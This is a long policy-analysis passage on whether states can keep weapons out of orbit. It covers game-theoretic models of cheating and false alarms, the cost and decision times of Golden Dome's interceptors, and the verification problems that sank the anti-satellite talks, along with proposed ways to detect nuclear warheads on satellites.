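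Weapons in orbit are also targets. Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome needs a price tag and a clear objective to succeed* raises the question of how the United States would defend its interceptors in space. Stein and colleagues cite a 1990 Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory study that put the cost advantage of small ground-launched anti-satellite missiles over undefended interceptors at about 40 to 1. They think China's and Russia's current missiles are probably much more expensive than those in the study. Even so, if both sides had weapons that could destroy the other's but couldn't survive an attack, each would have a reason to fire first in a crisis and would know that the other did too.

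Slow responses help a cheat too. Suppose that after discovering a weapon the rival needs L extra periods to build its own, and the cheat keeps getting T in the meantime. The condition becomes

q ≥ (1 − δ)(T − R) / {δ[δᴸ(T − P) − (T − R)]}

With the original payoffs and δ = 0.9, a delay of three periods raises the minimum q from 0.11 to 0.24, and a delay of five raises it to 0.61. With a delay of six, the state would cheat even if it were certain that its rival would discover the weapon at once.

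Delays of a few years are realistic. President Trump ordered work on space-based interceptors in January 2025, and the Space Force plans its first flight demonstrations for 2027 (Jamison, 2026, *Space Force Plans 2027 Flight Demonstrations for Golden Dome's Orbital Interceptors*). Simpler weapons might be quicker to field. Dinner (2026) reports in *1 private spacecraft intercepts another on Space Force's groundbreaking 'Victus Haze' mission* that the Space Force used privately built spacecraft for its first "tactical intercept" of a target in orbit, and suggests that a physical engagement might be next.

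The ability to respond quickly also makes a sudden breakout easier. In a breakout, a state that has kept its weapons out of orbit uses technology it developed for other purposes to arm faster than its rivals can respond. Satellites that can approach and grip other satellites would help, as would the capacity to build and launch thousands of spacecraft. A state may therefore believe that its rival is unarmed today and still not trust it to stay that way. In the assurance game described earlier, a state holds back only if it is at least two-thirds sure of its rival's restraint. If it is 90% sure that the rival has no weapons in orbit, but sees a 30% chance that an unarmed rival would break out in a crisis, its confidence in the rival's restraint is only 0.9 × 0.7, or 63%, so it deploys.

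### False alarms and forgiveness

Under the grim trigger, a single mistake can leave both states armed for good, even if neither has cheated. If one state has a 5% chance in each period of misreading an innocent manoeuvre as a deployment, mutual restraint lasts 20 periods on average. If both states independently have that chance of error, it lasts about ten.

Raju describes episodes in 2025 that show how such mistakes could arise. In March, American officials said China was practising "dogfighting" in space after five spacecraft manoeuvred close to one another. Raju objects that all five belonged to China and that nothing about the manoeuvres showed preparation for combat. In January, China launched a satellite to test refuelling in orbit but released little further information, and American experts speculated about the satellite's purpose after it manoeuvred in June and November. Raju may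 be too generous about the "dogfighting" case, since practice at close manoeuvring would be useful in a fight whatever its purpose. But a rival that treated every such episode as proof of a weapon would soon give up on restraint.

False alarms also make cheating more tempting, because a state that expects punishment anyway has less to lose. If e is the chance per period that a rival wrongly accuses a state that is restraining, the condition under the grim trigger becomes

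q ≥ (1 − δ)(T − R) / [δ(R − P)] + e(T − P)/(R − P)

With e = 0.05, the minimum q rises from 0.11 to 0.21. If deploying alone is worth 9, it rises from 0.33 to 0.53.

A more forgiving strategy is tit for tat, in which each state copies what it saw the other do in the previous period. A state therefore returns to restraint after it sees its rival disarm, but a mistake can still set off a long cycle of retaliation. Suppose the first state wrongly thinks the second has deployed. The first deploys in the next period, while the second, which saw only restraint, still restrains. In the period after that, the second copies the first's deployment and the first copies the second's restraint. They keep alternating, and each gets 5 in one period and 0 in the next, an average of 2.5 instead of 3. A second false alarm leaves both armed, and each then keeps its weapons because it correctly sees the other's.

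Another option is for both states to deploy for a fixed number of periods, k, and then return to restraint. The condition is then

q ≥ e + (T − R)[1 − δ + δe(1 − δᵏ)] / [δ(1 − δᵏ)(R − P)]

A longer punishment deters cheating more but wastes more time after a mistake. The table uses the original payoffs with δ = 0.9 and e = 0.05. Its last column assumes that nobody cheats and that only one state makes false accusations.

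| Response to an alarm | Minimum q for restraint | Long-run share of periods in restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Both deploy for good | 0.21 | 0% |
| Both deploy for ten periods | 0.27 | 67% |
| Both deploy for five periods | 0.37 | 80% |
| Both deploy for three periods | 0.51 | 87% |
| Both deploy for one period | No q is high enough | Restraint does not last |

Forgiveness therefore requires better detection, weapons that a state can withdraw on schedule, and a rival that can see they have gone. This is harder in orbit than in the model. A government that has spent years and billions of dollars on a constellation is unlikely to remove it after a few periods, and even if it does, its rival may suspect that some of the weapons are still there.

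Checking an alarm before responding can work better than forgiving afterwards. Suppose a state waits for a second sensor to confirm the first, and each sensor raises a false alarm 5% of the time and detects a real weapon half the time. If their errors are independent, the chance of a false alarm falls to 0.25%, so restraint lasts 400 periods on average under the grim trigger. The chance of detecting a real weapon falls to 25%, still well above the 12% needed. The errors may not be independent, though. A second telescope may confirm that a satellite moved, but it will record the same ambiguous manoeuvre, so both observers could easily misjudge its purpose in the same way. Asking the satellite's owner would provide different evidence, if the owner could answer convincingly.

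### Golden Dome's interceptors, from the American side

In a security dilemma, restraint can break down even if nobody misreads a manoeuvre, because a state can see what its rival is building and still disagree with the rival about its purpose. The clearest current case is Golden Dome, which the United States presents as a shield for its own territory, but whose interceptors would be weapons in orbit.

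As of late 2026, Golden Dome has no operational interceptors in orbit, but it could need a vast constellation of them, as Scoles describes in *Golden Dome could require thousands of missile interceptors in orbit*. The Pentagon has not published the number it wants, so the best-known figure comes from the Congressional Budget Office. In May 2026, the office estimated the cost of a system that would broadly meet the aims of Trump's order. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* quotes the estimate at length. The system includes 7,800 interceptors, which could engage only ten missiles at once.

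Stopping ten missiles takes thousands of interceptors. An interceptor has to reach a missile while its motors are still burning, which gives it three to five minutes at most, so it has to orbit low, at about 300 to 500 kilometres. At that height it can't stay above one place, so at any moment most of the constellation is too far from the launch site to help. If each missile needs two shots, keeping the necessary 20 interceptors within reach at all times takes a constellation of 7,800. Air resistance also brings each one down after about five years, so maintaining the constellation for 20 years would take roughly 30,000 satellites.

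Stein and colleagues reach similar numbers with their own model. They find that, under reasonable assumptions, the United States would need more than 5,000 interceptors to stop a handful of fast-burning North Korean missiles. It would need several thousand against China's silos in the best case and tens of thousands in less favourable ones.

CBO estimates that Golden Dome will cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years, including $743 billion for the interceptors. General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, says it will stay within $185 billion. The two figures may not cover the same things, because CBO thinks the Pentagon's is for a shorter period and perhaps a smaller system, or leaves out money from other budgets. Todd Harrison of the American Enterprise Institute projects a cost between $250 billion and $2.4 trillion, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost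 $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*.

The programme's funding is uncertain because it relies on reconciliation, a procedure that lets the majority in Congress pass extra spending. It received $24.4 billion that way last year, and almost all of the $17.5 billion requested for this year depends on the same route (Novelly, 2026, *Senators question Golden Dome feasibility*). In November a draft Senate bill cut the request sharply, and the Republican-led committee behind it warned that relying on reconciliation "threatens" the programme (Lawrence, 2026, *Appropriators slash Trump’s $17B Golden Dome request in draft bill*). The White House then asked Congress to allow another $5 billion under a stopgap spending law (Aviation Week, *Golden Dome, Munitions Funding Protections Needed*).

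Work on Golden Dome continues in the meantime with money the programme has already committed, its deputy director says in DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026). The Space Force has awarded 12 companies contracts worth up to $3.2 billion in total for work on interceptors. SpaceX and Northrop Grumman completed ground tests in August, according to *SpaceX, Northrop Grumman complete Golden Dome tests* (Mullick, 2026). The Space Force plans flight demonstrations next year and aims to show a working capability as part of the wider system by 2028. But in *Former DoD Official Warns Golden Dome May Not Outlive Trump Presidency* (Waterman, 2026), a former Pentagon official warns that the programme may not outlast Trump's presidency, partly because of its cost and its close association with him.

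These doubts may do little to reassure rivals, because a state that needs years to develop a countermeasure has to start before it knows whether Congress will pay for the interceptors. The United States could therefore provoke a response to a shield it never builds.

### The Chinese and Russian view

China and Russia condemned the plan soon after its announcement. Raju quotes a Russian official as saying that it "puts an end to the prospects of strategic offensive arms reduction" and that Russia might have to expand its nuclear and missile arsenals. In a joint statement in May 2025, the two governments accused the United States of turning space into "an arena for armed confrontation". In a white paper that November, China described the plan as "undermining the global strategic balance".

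A shield that can stop only ten missiles can still worry states with hundreds, because their planners have to consider what would happen after an American first strike. CBO says Russia or China could overwhelm the system it costed, but if a first strike had destroyed most of their missiles, even a small shield might stop some of those that remained. That would weaken the threat of retaliation that protects them. Their planners also have to allow for the United States expanding a system that worked. SpaceWar reports that the Pentagon's 2026 National Defense Strategy includes the aim of defeating "large missile barrages".

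American officials say they are answering threats that already exist. General Chance Saltzman, as head of the Space Force, said in February 2026 that "our adversaries have already put interceptors in space" and that the United States wanted to restore the balance. When TWZ asked what he meant, a Space Force spokesperson mentioned anti-satellite missiles launched from the ground and the air, and "capabilities like the SJ-21, which has a grappling arm". Of these examples, only the SJ-21, or Shijian-21, was in orbit. It is a dual-use Chinese satellite that towed away a dead one. The American case became stronger in October, when China reportedly fired a satellite-based weapon at a missile (Novelly, 2026, *China space weapons test puts spotlight on Trump's Golden Dome*).

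Saltzman argues more broadly that a government has a duty to protect its citizens from China's growing range of missiles and from threats in space. This is a reasonable aim, but it makes mutual restraint harder to achieve. Restraint can last in a repeated game because each state can reward the other's restraint with its own. But the United States wants interceptors mainly to stop missiles launched from the ground, including North Korea's, so it would still have a reason to build them even if China put no weapons in orbit. An agreement limited to weapons in orbit would not address Washington's main concern.

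Stein and colleagues expect rivals to respond in ways that would weaken the shield without threatening other satellites, such as building more missiles or making them burn out faster. The physicist Richard Garwin argued in 1990 that a missile only 5% heavier could finish burning in 100 seconds, which would leave interceptors much less time to reach it. They also expect responses that would make orbit more dangerous, including anti-satellite missiles, lasers that blind sensors, explosive "space mines" and nuclear weapons in orbit. China and Russia would probably describe these as defensive too, because they would be meant to preserve the ability to retaliate, but the United States would see them as new threats to its satellites and a reason for more weapons of its own.

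It is harder to say how much of this would result from Golden Dome. Raju notes that China and Russia were already modernising their nuclear forces, so they might have built many of the same weapons anyway. She is more confident that the plan will make arms control harder.

### Fifteen seconds to decide

Space-based interceptors also leave very little time to correct a false alarm. Stein and colleagues consider "release times" of 45, 30 and 15 seconds, measured from a missile's launch to the moment an interceptor sets off towards it. In that time the system has to detect the launch, judge whether it is a threat, choose an interceptor and send the order.

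The longest release time is already optimistic compared with a 2003 American Physical Society study, which assumed 45 seconds for solid-fuel missiles and 65 for liquid-fuel ones. Much of that time was spent waiting for the missile to climb above the clouds, where satellites could see it. A release time of 15 seconds would require a breakthrough in sensors and a highly automated command system, and would leave "functionally no decision time". Stein and colleagues warn that such a system might attack a peaceful space launch or a sounding rocket (a small rocket that carries scientific instruments).

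The United States has a strong financial reason to accept that risk. A longer release time leaves each interceptor less time to reach its target, so the United States needs more interceptors to keep one close enough. In the North Korean case, Stein and colleagues find that the change in release time roughly doubles the size of the constellation. They infer that CBO assumed about 15 seconds, although its report does not state a figure. If so, giving people time to check an alarm would mean buying more than the 7,800 interceptors in CBO's estimate or accepting a less capable shield.

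A rival could also trigger false alarms on purpose. Stein and colleagues imagine China regularly launching sounding rockets whose boosters look like the first stage of a DF-31, a Chinese long-range nuclear missile, to an infrared sensor. An automated system might use up its interceptors on these cheap decoys. It might also attack a real Chinese space launch, and Beijing would then have to decide whether the attack was a mistake.

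## Can a rival tell whether a satellite is armed?

A state can only respond to a weapon it has noticed, so restraint in orbit depends on whether rivals can detect weapons there. Finding a satellite is fairly easy, but recognising it as a weapon is much harder. Suppose a rival tracks 95% of new satellites but would recognise only one in ten of the weapons among them. Its chance of detecting a weapon is then 9.5% per period, below the 11% that deterred cheating in the repeated game. Perfect tracking would raise it only to 10%.

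### What outsiders can observe

Radars and telescopes find most satellites without help from their owners. Huber (2026), in *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation*, counts 44,964 catalogued objects in orbit, of which 16,946 are payloads (satellites and other cargo, not spent rockets or debris). The US military publishes a catalogue of orbits that anyone can search for unusual movements. Other evidence comes from launches, radio signals and satellites that fly close enough to take pictures.

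| Observation | What outsiders can learn | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | Its time and place, and the most the rocket could have carried | What it did carry |
| Orbit | Which other satellites it will pass, and when | Why the owner chose that orbit |
| Manoeuvres | Whether it can approach another satellite | Whether it is inspecting, practising or preparing to attack |
| Released object | That the satellite had something aboard, and how fast it left | Whether the object is an inspector, a target or a projectile |
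| Radio signals | Whether the satellite is working, and on which frequencies | The content of encrypted commands |
| Close-up images | Antennas, engines and robotic arms on the outside | Anything inside, including the software |

Tracking helps identify objects but cannot verify what they carry, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *Verifying the Prohibition on the Placement of Nuclear Weapons in Outer Space* (2026), which summarises a meeting of officials and experts there. Only a handful of countries have advanced tracking systems, so the rest would have to take an accusation largely on trust.

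Russia launched Kosmos 2553 in February 2022 into an unusual orbit about 2,000 kilometres up. Trackers know the orbit precisely and later saw the satellite tumbling, but governments still disagree about its purpose. Russia said it was testing how electronics cope with radiation, according to Live Science's *US military confirms weapons in orbit* (2026). American officials, who suspect that the satellite was helping to develop a nuclear anti-satellite weapon, replied that the radiation there was too weak for such tests. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with Cosmic Protons* (Danagoulian, 2025) describes the radiation in that orbit as very harsh, though this doesn't settle whether it would suit the tests Russia described.

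Rivals face the same problem with American satellites. When the US Air Force Secretary acknowledged weapons in orbit in September 2026, he did not say what kind or how many. Rivals cannot tell from the published orbits which satellites he meant.

Inspecting a satellite from close range gives only limited evidence of whether it is armed. Danagoulian lists several recent approaches, including an American satellite that passed about 12 kilometres from a Chinese one and a Russian satellite that came within 4 kilometres of a commercial Intelsat satellite in 2022. A camera at that distance might pick out a robotic arm. But the dispute over Shijian-21, which everyone agrees can grip another satellite, is about what China would use it to grip. Software is even harder to judge, because an owner can change it after launch.

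### Machine analysis of manoeuvres

Thousands of satellites are in orbit, so analysts need help finding the few whose movements deserve attention. In *PairWatch*, Kwon and Yoon (2026) used only the public catalogue to train a program to find satellites that deliberately approach others. Earlier programs examined one satellite at a time. That method detects approaches poorly, because the satellite being approached often does nothing unusual, while an ordinary orbit correction can look suspicious.

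PairWatch examines a pair of satellites over 14 days. For each hour, it uses the rate at which the distance between them is changing, their relative speed and the angle between their orbits. It does not use the distance itself, because harmless satellites can fly close together and an attacker can wait far away. It then looks for an approach followed by a retreat.

Kwon and Yoon tested PairWatch on 11 real approaches by Russian inspection satellites between 2017 and 2020, along with simulated approaches and harmless pairs. They measured AUROC, the chance that a program rates a randomly chosen approach as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless pair. A perfect program scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. A program that examined single satellites scored 0.23 on the real approaches. PairWatch scored 0.87 overall, and 1.00 when the harmless pairs were routine ones, such as neighbouring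 Starlink satellites.

The exception was TerraSAR-X and TanDEM-X, two radar satellites that fly in formation and come within about 120 metres of each other. PairWatch and its closest competitors all scored only about 0.60 on this pair. Friendly formation flying and a hostile approach can produce nearly the same relative motion, so a better program may not solve this problem if it uses the same data.

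PairWatch's perfect score may not hold for new approaches. Kwon and Yoon conclude that the score was not an accident of their small sample, because it held in all 1,000 random resamplings of the data. But if every real approach in the data scores higher than every routine pair, the same must be true of any selection from that data, so resampling can't show how PairWatch would score a new one. Better evidence, though from only one case, comes from Shijian-21's approach to the dead BeiDou satellite, which was outside the training data and in a much higher orbit. Encouragingly, PairWatch rated it more suspicious than 89% of the test cases.

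The same case shows how coarse the public data can be. Kwon and Yoon calculate that the two satellites were closest on 22 January 2022, at 0.91 kilometres apart, but the satellites were already docked together by then.

Even a good program would raise many false alarms when screening a whole catalogue. Suppose it screens 10,000 pairs, of which ten are real approaches, and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Even if it caught all ten approaches, it would also raise about 100 false alarms, so about nine alarms in ten would be false. A correct alarm would not show whether the approaching satellite was armed, and a program like this could not detect a weapon that stayed dormant until a war.

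### When a deal can do without inspection

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, ask why rivals so seldom agree to avoid the cost of an arms race. They argue that fear of secret cheating does not fully explain this, because a state could let its rival inspect it. They start with a deal without inspections, in which one state might arm and the other watches it with its own satellites, radars and spies.

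In their model, the two states bargain over disputed matters worth 1 in each period. The watching state offers the other a generous share in return for not arming. If it sees signs of cheating, it withdraws the offer and the deal collapses, perhaps into an arms race or a war. A deal without inspection can hold only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ −k + δλ[W − V]

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
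|---|---|---|
| δ | How much the next period counts relative to this one | 0.9 |
| λ | The chance that one period of secret work produces the weapon | 0.1 |
| τ | The chance that the watching state detects secret work that has not yet succeeded | To be found |
| k | The cost of one period of secret work | 0.2 |
| S | What the two states together save by having a deal | 1 |
| W | What conflict would be worth to the cheating state once it had the weapon | 8 |
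| V | What the cheating state gets if the deal collapses | 3 |

The right-hand side is the temptation to cheat, which is the gain from getting the weapon (W − V) multiplied by the chance of success, minus the cost of trying. The left-hand side is what the cheating state risks. S is the largest reward the watching state can offer without ending up worse off than with no deal. The cheating state loses that reward if it gets the weapon, which the model assumes everyone then notices, or if the watching state catches it trying before it succeeds.

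In the example, the disputed matters are worth 10 over all periods (1/(1 − 0.9)). Without a deal, an arms race leaves the watching state with 6 and the other with 3, and wastes the remaining 1. The temptation to cheat is −0.2 + 0.9 × 0.1 × (8 − 3), or 0.25. The deal holds if the left-hand side, 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9τ), or 0.09 + 0.81τ, is at least that large, which requires τ to be at least about 0.20. These numbers also meet a condition in Coe and Vaynman's appendix, that the state would want to arm without a deal (k must be below 0.45 here).

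Suppose the state can arm more quickly, so that λ is 0.2. The temptation rises to 0.70 and the left-hand side becomes 0.18 + 0.72τ, so τ must be at least 0.72. This matters in orbit because a state with servicing satellites may need little time to turn them into weapons. Their dual use also lowers τ, because work on a servicing satellite looks innocent.

The model assumes that the watching state never raises a false alarm and that a finished weapon becomes public at once. Both assumptions fit orbital weapons poorly. A state might keep a weapon in orbit for years without rivals recognising it.

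### Why inspection may not rescue the deal

Inspection raises τ. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspection revealed only whether a state was cheating, some level of it would always make a deal possible, however strong the temptation to cheat. The inspected state would have no reason to refuse, because a deal that prevents a costly arms race can leave both sides better off.

But inspectors may also learn things that would help them in a war. Someone who gets close enough to a spy satellite to check it for weapons might learn how good its cameras are, how far it can manoeuvre and where it is easiest to damage. Because of this transparency–security trade-off, inspections have to reveal enough to catch cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather use what it has learned than keep the deal.

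The upper bound comes from what the inspected state could get by expelling the inspectors and starting to arm openly. The deal has to give it at least that much. What is left for the inspecting state must be worth at least as much as attacking or starting an arms race with the help of what its inspectors have learned. Its value from such a conflict can therefore be no more than

1/(1 − δ) + k/δ − λW − (1 − λ)V

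The inspecting state would get a payoff of 6 from a conflict without inspection. Inspection may add up to 0.72 to this if arming is slow (λ = 0.1), for a total of 6.72, but only up to 0.22 if arming is fast, for a total of 6.22.

| | Slow arming (λ = 0.1) | Fast arming (λ = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum chance of detection | About 20% | About 72% |
| Most that inspection may add to the inspector's value from conflict | 0.72 | 0.22 |

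Faster arming makes a deal harder to reach because it requires more inspection and leaves less room for the harm that inspection does. Suppose that surveillance without inspection gives a 10% chance of detection, and that each further ten percentage points exposes secrets worth 0.1 to the inspector. With slow arming, a detection chance of a little over 20% is enough, which exposes secrets worth about 0.1, so a deal is possible. With fast arming, the chance would have to reach 72%, which would expose secrets worth more than 0.6, so no amount of inspection works.

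Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in several earlier negotiations. Between the world wars, the naval powers agreed to limit large warships without inspections, because spies could easily watch ships that took years to build in open yards. Aircraft were harder to limit, since a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers. Inspectors could have checked the factories, but Britain opposed general inspection, partly because it would have exposed the "bareness of the cupboard", as the head of its navy described its small stock of weapons.

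A state's refusal to allow an inspection does not prove that it is hiding weapons. Before the 2003 war, Iraq obstructed visits to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the office responsible for his security because it feared that the United States would use what inspectors learned to overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, although Iraq had none. Similarly, a state that refuses to let another country's satellite inspect its own might be trying to keep a camera secret rather than a weapon.

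The trade-off can sometimes be eased. In the talks that led to the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept them on its own territory. Negotiators settled on narrower inspections, helped by a sensor at a missile factory that could recognise a banned missile without revealing details of permitted ones.

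The arms races that Coe and Vaynman study account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. This shows that the trade-off has arisen in important cases, but not that it caused most failures of arms control, because Coe and Vaynman chose which cases to study and other obstacles were often present too.

### Space technology and the "dead zone"

The severity of the trade-off depends partly on the technology. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) classify 24 armament technologies by how easily outsiders can tell military uses from civilian ones, and by how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use them. A technology needs closer inspection when its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, and inspecting it exposes more secrets when it is widely used. The study covers 29 episodes because some technologies changed over time.

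| | Narrow range of uses | Wide range of uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell military from civilian | Space technology 1957–1970; long-range rockets from 1970 | Sixteen technologies, including warships and aircraft |
| Hard to tell military from civilian | Six technologies, including nuclear and chemical | Space technology from 1970; cyber weapons; motor vehicles; biotechnology from 1953; drones from 2006 |

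Vaynman and Volpe use the term "dead zone" for technologies where states need intrusive inspection but cannot safely accept it. Of the five technologies they place there, only biotechnology is covered by an arms control agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems.

According to one argument, military and civilian satellites in the early years of spaceflight looked different, followed different patterns and did only a few jobs. An American intelligence report of 1966 said it would be "extremely difficult to conceal" a Soviet programme to put bombs in orbit. The Outer Space Treaty, signed a year later, did not provide for inspection of satellites.

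From the early 1970s, satellites could do both military and peaceful work in similar orbits. Crewed space stations and the American Space Shuttle were designed to meet other spacecraft, so they raised the same suspicions as today's servicing satellites. Inspection became more necessary and more revealing as satellites became part of ordinary military operations and companies began to sell satellite services.

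*Modern arms control verification for the Outer Space Treaty* (Porteous, 2025) gives reason to doubt that the early period was so easy. In 1962 a secret committee told President Kennedy that the United States could not detect a nuclear weapon in orbit, and unanimously opposed a ban. Defence officials also feared that inspection would expose America's new spy satellites. Kennedy asked whether the United States had to insist on inspection, and a Soviet diplomat later said privately that Moscow had been "very wary" of it too. After the Americans dropped the demand, the two sides agreed to a United Nations resolution in October 1963, whose wording later became part of the treaty.

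The two accounts are easier to reconcile if we distinguish a single weapon from a whole programme. American intelligence might have missed one warhead on one satellite, but would probably have noticed the tests and launches needed for a large force. One of Kennedy's advisers said there would be reason to worry "if 100 to 500 objects appeared in orbit". The ban may therefore have been acceptable partly because a little cheating did not seem very dangerous. That reasoning is less reassuring today, because thousands of satellites are in orbit and a single nuclear explosion could damage many of them.

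The classification also involves judgement. Vaynman and Volpe count military aircraft as easy to distinguish from civilian ones, but the British and American officials whom Coe and Vaynman quote from the 1920s and 1930s thought the two were hard to tell apart. Only five technologies fall in the "dead zone", so one or two different judgements could noticeably change the pattern. Still, the rise in dual use in space after 1970 is well documented, and negotiators struggled with it in the anti-satellite talks.

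### The failed anti-satellite talks

The United States and the Soviet Union tried three times to limit anti-satellite weapons, in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89. Vaynman and Volpe use declassified documents to trace how dual use affected each attempt.

In 1978 President Carter sought a verifiable ban on anti-satellite weapons. His officials already expected verification to be "extremely difficult", because so many spacecraft with other purposes could also serve as weapons. The hardest case was the American Space Shuttle, which had yet to fly. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include it in the ban, fearing that it could attack their satellites or even drop a nuclear bomb on Moscow. The Americans replied that they would never use it as an anti-satellite weapon, but struggled to find a way for the Soviet side to check. The Americans also worried that Soviet satellites might hide weapons.

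The Shuttle dispute was much like today's argument over Shijian-21. The United States knew its own intentions and thought the Soviet request unreasonable, while Soviet officials had to consider what the Shuttle could do.

When the Soviet Union made new proposals in the early 1980s, George Shultz, the American Secretary of State, rejected them because they were difficult to verify. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that the anti-satellite capability built into spacecraft with other missions made it "impossible to verify compliance" with a comprehensive ban. It said inspection could help in principle but might disclose information that would create "an unacceptable risk". This objection to inspection is very close to Coe and Vaynman's upper bound.

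In the last round of talks, American officials again stressed that on-site inspection was important but would not accept its risks. Yet in the same years, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to detailed inspections of nuclear missiles in treaties signed in 1987 and 1991.

A common alternative explanation for the failed talks is that relations between the superpowers were too poor for an agreement. Détente, the easing of tension in the 1970s, ended when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. Vaynman and Volpe answer that the talks had stalled well before the invasion. The two sides also signed SALT II, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons, in June 1979. Poor relations may help explain the failure of 1981–82, but not that of 1987–89, when relations were improving fast.

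Domestic politics may also help explain why rivals reach arms control deals. Vaynman argues in *Enemies in Agreement* that political upheaval in a rival state makes its intentions less certain, so an adversary that had expected cheating may take a chance on a deal with strict monitoring. The 1987 missile treaty fits this argument, because the United States signed it when it was unsure what the new Soviet leaders wanted. But the same uncertainty surrounded the anti-satellite talks, so it can't explain by itself why they failed and the missile talks succeeded.

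The strongest alternative explanation is that the United States wanted to avoid limits on what it could do in space. Limits on anti-satellite weapons might have restricted Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, so his administration had a reason to emphasise verification problems even if it would have rejected a verifiable ban. Vaynman and Volpe reply in general terms that military advantage cannot explain why states fail to limit weapons that are costly or destabilising for both sides, but that reply is weak if one side expected to win the competition.

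Verification was harder in space than for missiles, and Washington also had a space weapons programme it wanted to protect, so the success of the missile treaties does not show which of these prevented a similar agreement there. The 1978–79 talks are better evidence that dual use was the obstacle, because Carter wanted a ban, his officials worried about verification in private as well as in public, and the main dispute was about a civilian spacecraft. The documents for the Reagan years are consistent with either explanation.

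### Looking for a nuclear weapon in orbit

Unlike grappling arms or jammers, nuclear weapons contain material that reveals what they are. Uranium and plutonium emit radiation, and they release neutrons when energetic particles strike them. Researchers have therefore proposed ways to check whether a satellite carries a warhead without opening it, though none has yet flown for this purpose.

| Method | Distance | Time | Does it need the owner's cooperation? |
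|---|---|---|---|
| Detect neutrons that natural radiation knocks out of a warhead | 4 km | About a week | Probably, to stay that close for so long |
| Fire a photon beam from alongside and detect the neutrons it releases | Up to 1.76 km | About six minutes | Yes |
| Fire a stronger photon beam while flying past | Up to 0.71 or 2.91 km, depending on the design | Up to a second | Yes |
| Measure gamma rays from the payload | Close range | Longer from further away | Not necessarily |
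| Pass X-rays through the satellite | Three satellites have to stay in line | Longer from further away | Yes |
| Inspect the payload before launch | On the ground | Before each launch | Yes |

Danagoulian, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, designed his neutron method for a satellite in the orbit of Kosmos 2553. That orbit passes through the inner Van Allen belt, where the Earth's magnetic field traps fast protons. When these protons hit the uranium in a thermonuclear weapon, they knock out neutrons. A detector about 30 centimetres across could pick up some of them from 4 kilometres away.

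The signal would be very faint. By Danagoulian's figures, a little under 1,200 of the weapon's neutrons would reach the detector in 7.2 days, and it would register about five of them. If the average is five, the chance of registering at least one is 1 − e⁻⁵, or just over 99%. His simulations put the chance of a false alarm from stray neutrons below 1.1%. Ten detectors at a distance of 1 kilometre would need about an hour.

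An owner could make detection harder by shielding the weapon. Danagoulian calculates that 20 centimetres of polyethylene would let through only 3.4% of the neutrons, so the detector would have to be about 1.6 by 1.7 metres to detect the weapon in the same time. But the shielding would also trap the weapon's heat, which might damage it over the years. Lead and tungsten also release neutrons, so a positive result would suggest a warhead but not quite prove it. Because the method relies on natural radiation, it works much better in the inner belt than in the lower orbits where most satellites fly.

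Distance is a political problem as well as a technical one. Danagoulian considers 4 to 10 kilometres acceptable because satellites have already come that close without causing a serious crisis, but staying nearby for a week is different from flying past. In *Detecting hidden nuclear weapons in space may be possible using cosmic rays* (Kovac, 2026), nuclear non-proliferation expert Jeffrey Lewis warns of political repercussions. Brian Weeden of the Aerospace Corporation told Live Science that a workable system would need the cooperation of the satellite's owner.

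Huber's proposal is meant for large constellations, where a state could hide a warhead among thousands of similar satellites. An inspecting satellite would fire a narrow beam of high-energy photons at its target. If the target carried a warhead, the beam would split some of the warhead's atoms, releasing neutrons that a detector could pick up. The radiation dose would be less than 1% of what the target receives naturally in five years, so the beam should do no harm.

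Using the real orbits of 7,852 Starlink satellites, Huber simulates a fleet of 69 inspector spacecraft that could check all of them within five years, with a 90% chance of finding a single warhead. A mixed fleet of 20, including four that inspect satellites while flying past them, could do the same. Some satellites are in awkward orbits, and leaving 67 of them to another kind of inspection would reduce the fleet of 69 by 11.

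Inspecting a random sample would be cheaper. If inspectors check a fraction f of the satellites and recognise a warhead with probability κ, the chance of finding at least one of D warheads is approximately

1 − (1 − κf)ᴰ

With f = 0.1, κ = 0.9 and five warheads, this is about 37%, and it would take only 17 of the simpler inspectors. Huber thinks such a risk might be enough to deter a violation. But that risk is spread over a five-year campaign and is equivalent to about 9% a year. A state that put up only one warhead would face a 9% risk over the whole five years, or less than 2% a year. One warhead could be enough, because a single explosion would promptly affect about a fifth of low Earth orbit, and the radiation it left could damage satellites for months or years. Sampling is therefore least likely to catch a small deployment, which might be the most plausible violation.

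The equipment does not exist yet either. The main missing part is a powerful, very fast laser that can work in space to produce the beam. The inspector would also have to come within 3 kilometres of its target, and any satellite could avoid it by manoeuvring. Huber concludes that the method needs a treaty. Owners would keep a satellite in its orbit before an inspection, and both sides would agree on safe approaches, radiation limits and how to repeat a doubtful test.

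Few participants in the GCSP meeting thought a formal verification agreement was feasible at present. Participants generally preferred to combine tracking data from governments and companies with voluntary declarations and agreed rules for close approaches, and hoped that inspection might gradually become accepted practice. Some doubted that anyone would trust an effort led by the United States, and suggested sharing the technology or the data with neutral countries.

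The trade-off between transparency and security may be milder for nuclear weapons than for weapons in general, because an inspector only has to find out whether a warhead is present. Porteous suggests sensors that would reveal this and nothing else about the satellite, much like the sensor at the missile factory. Secrecy about spy satellites is also a smaller obstacle than it was. Huber calculates that 40% of orbital launch attempts carried spy satellites in the year before the Outer Space Treaty opened for signature, compared with 5% now.

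However, an inspection satellite that can follow thousands of others and fire a beam at them from close range would itself resemble a weapon. Huber therefore expects other states would need to examine inspection satellites on the ground before launch.

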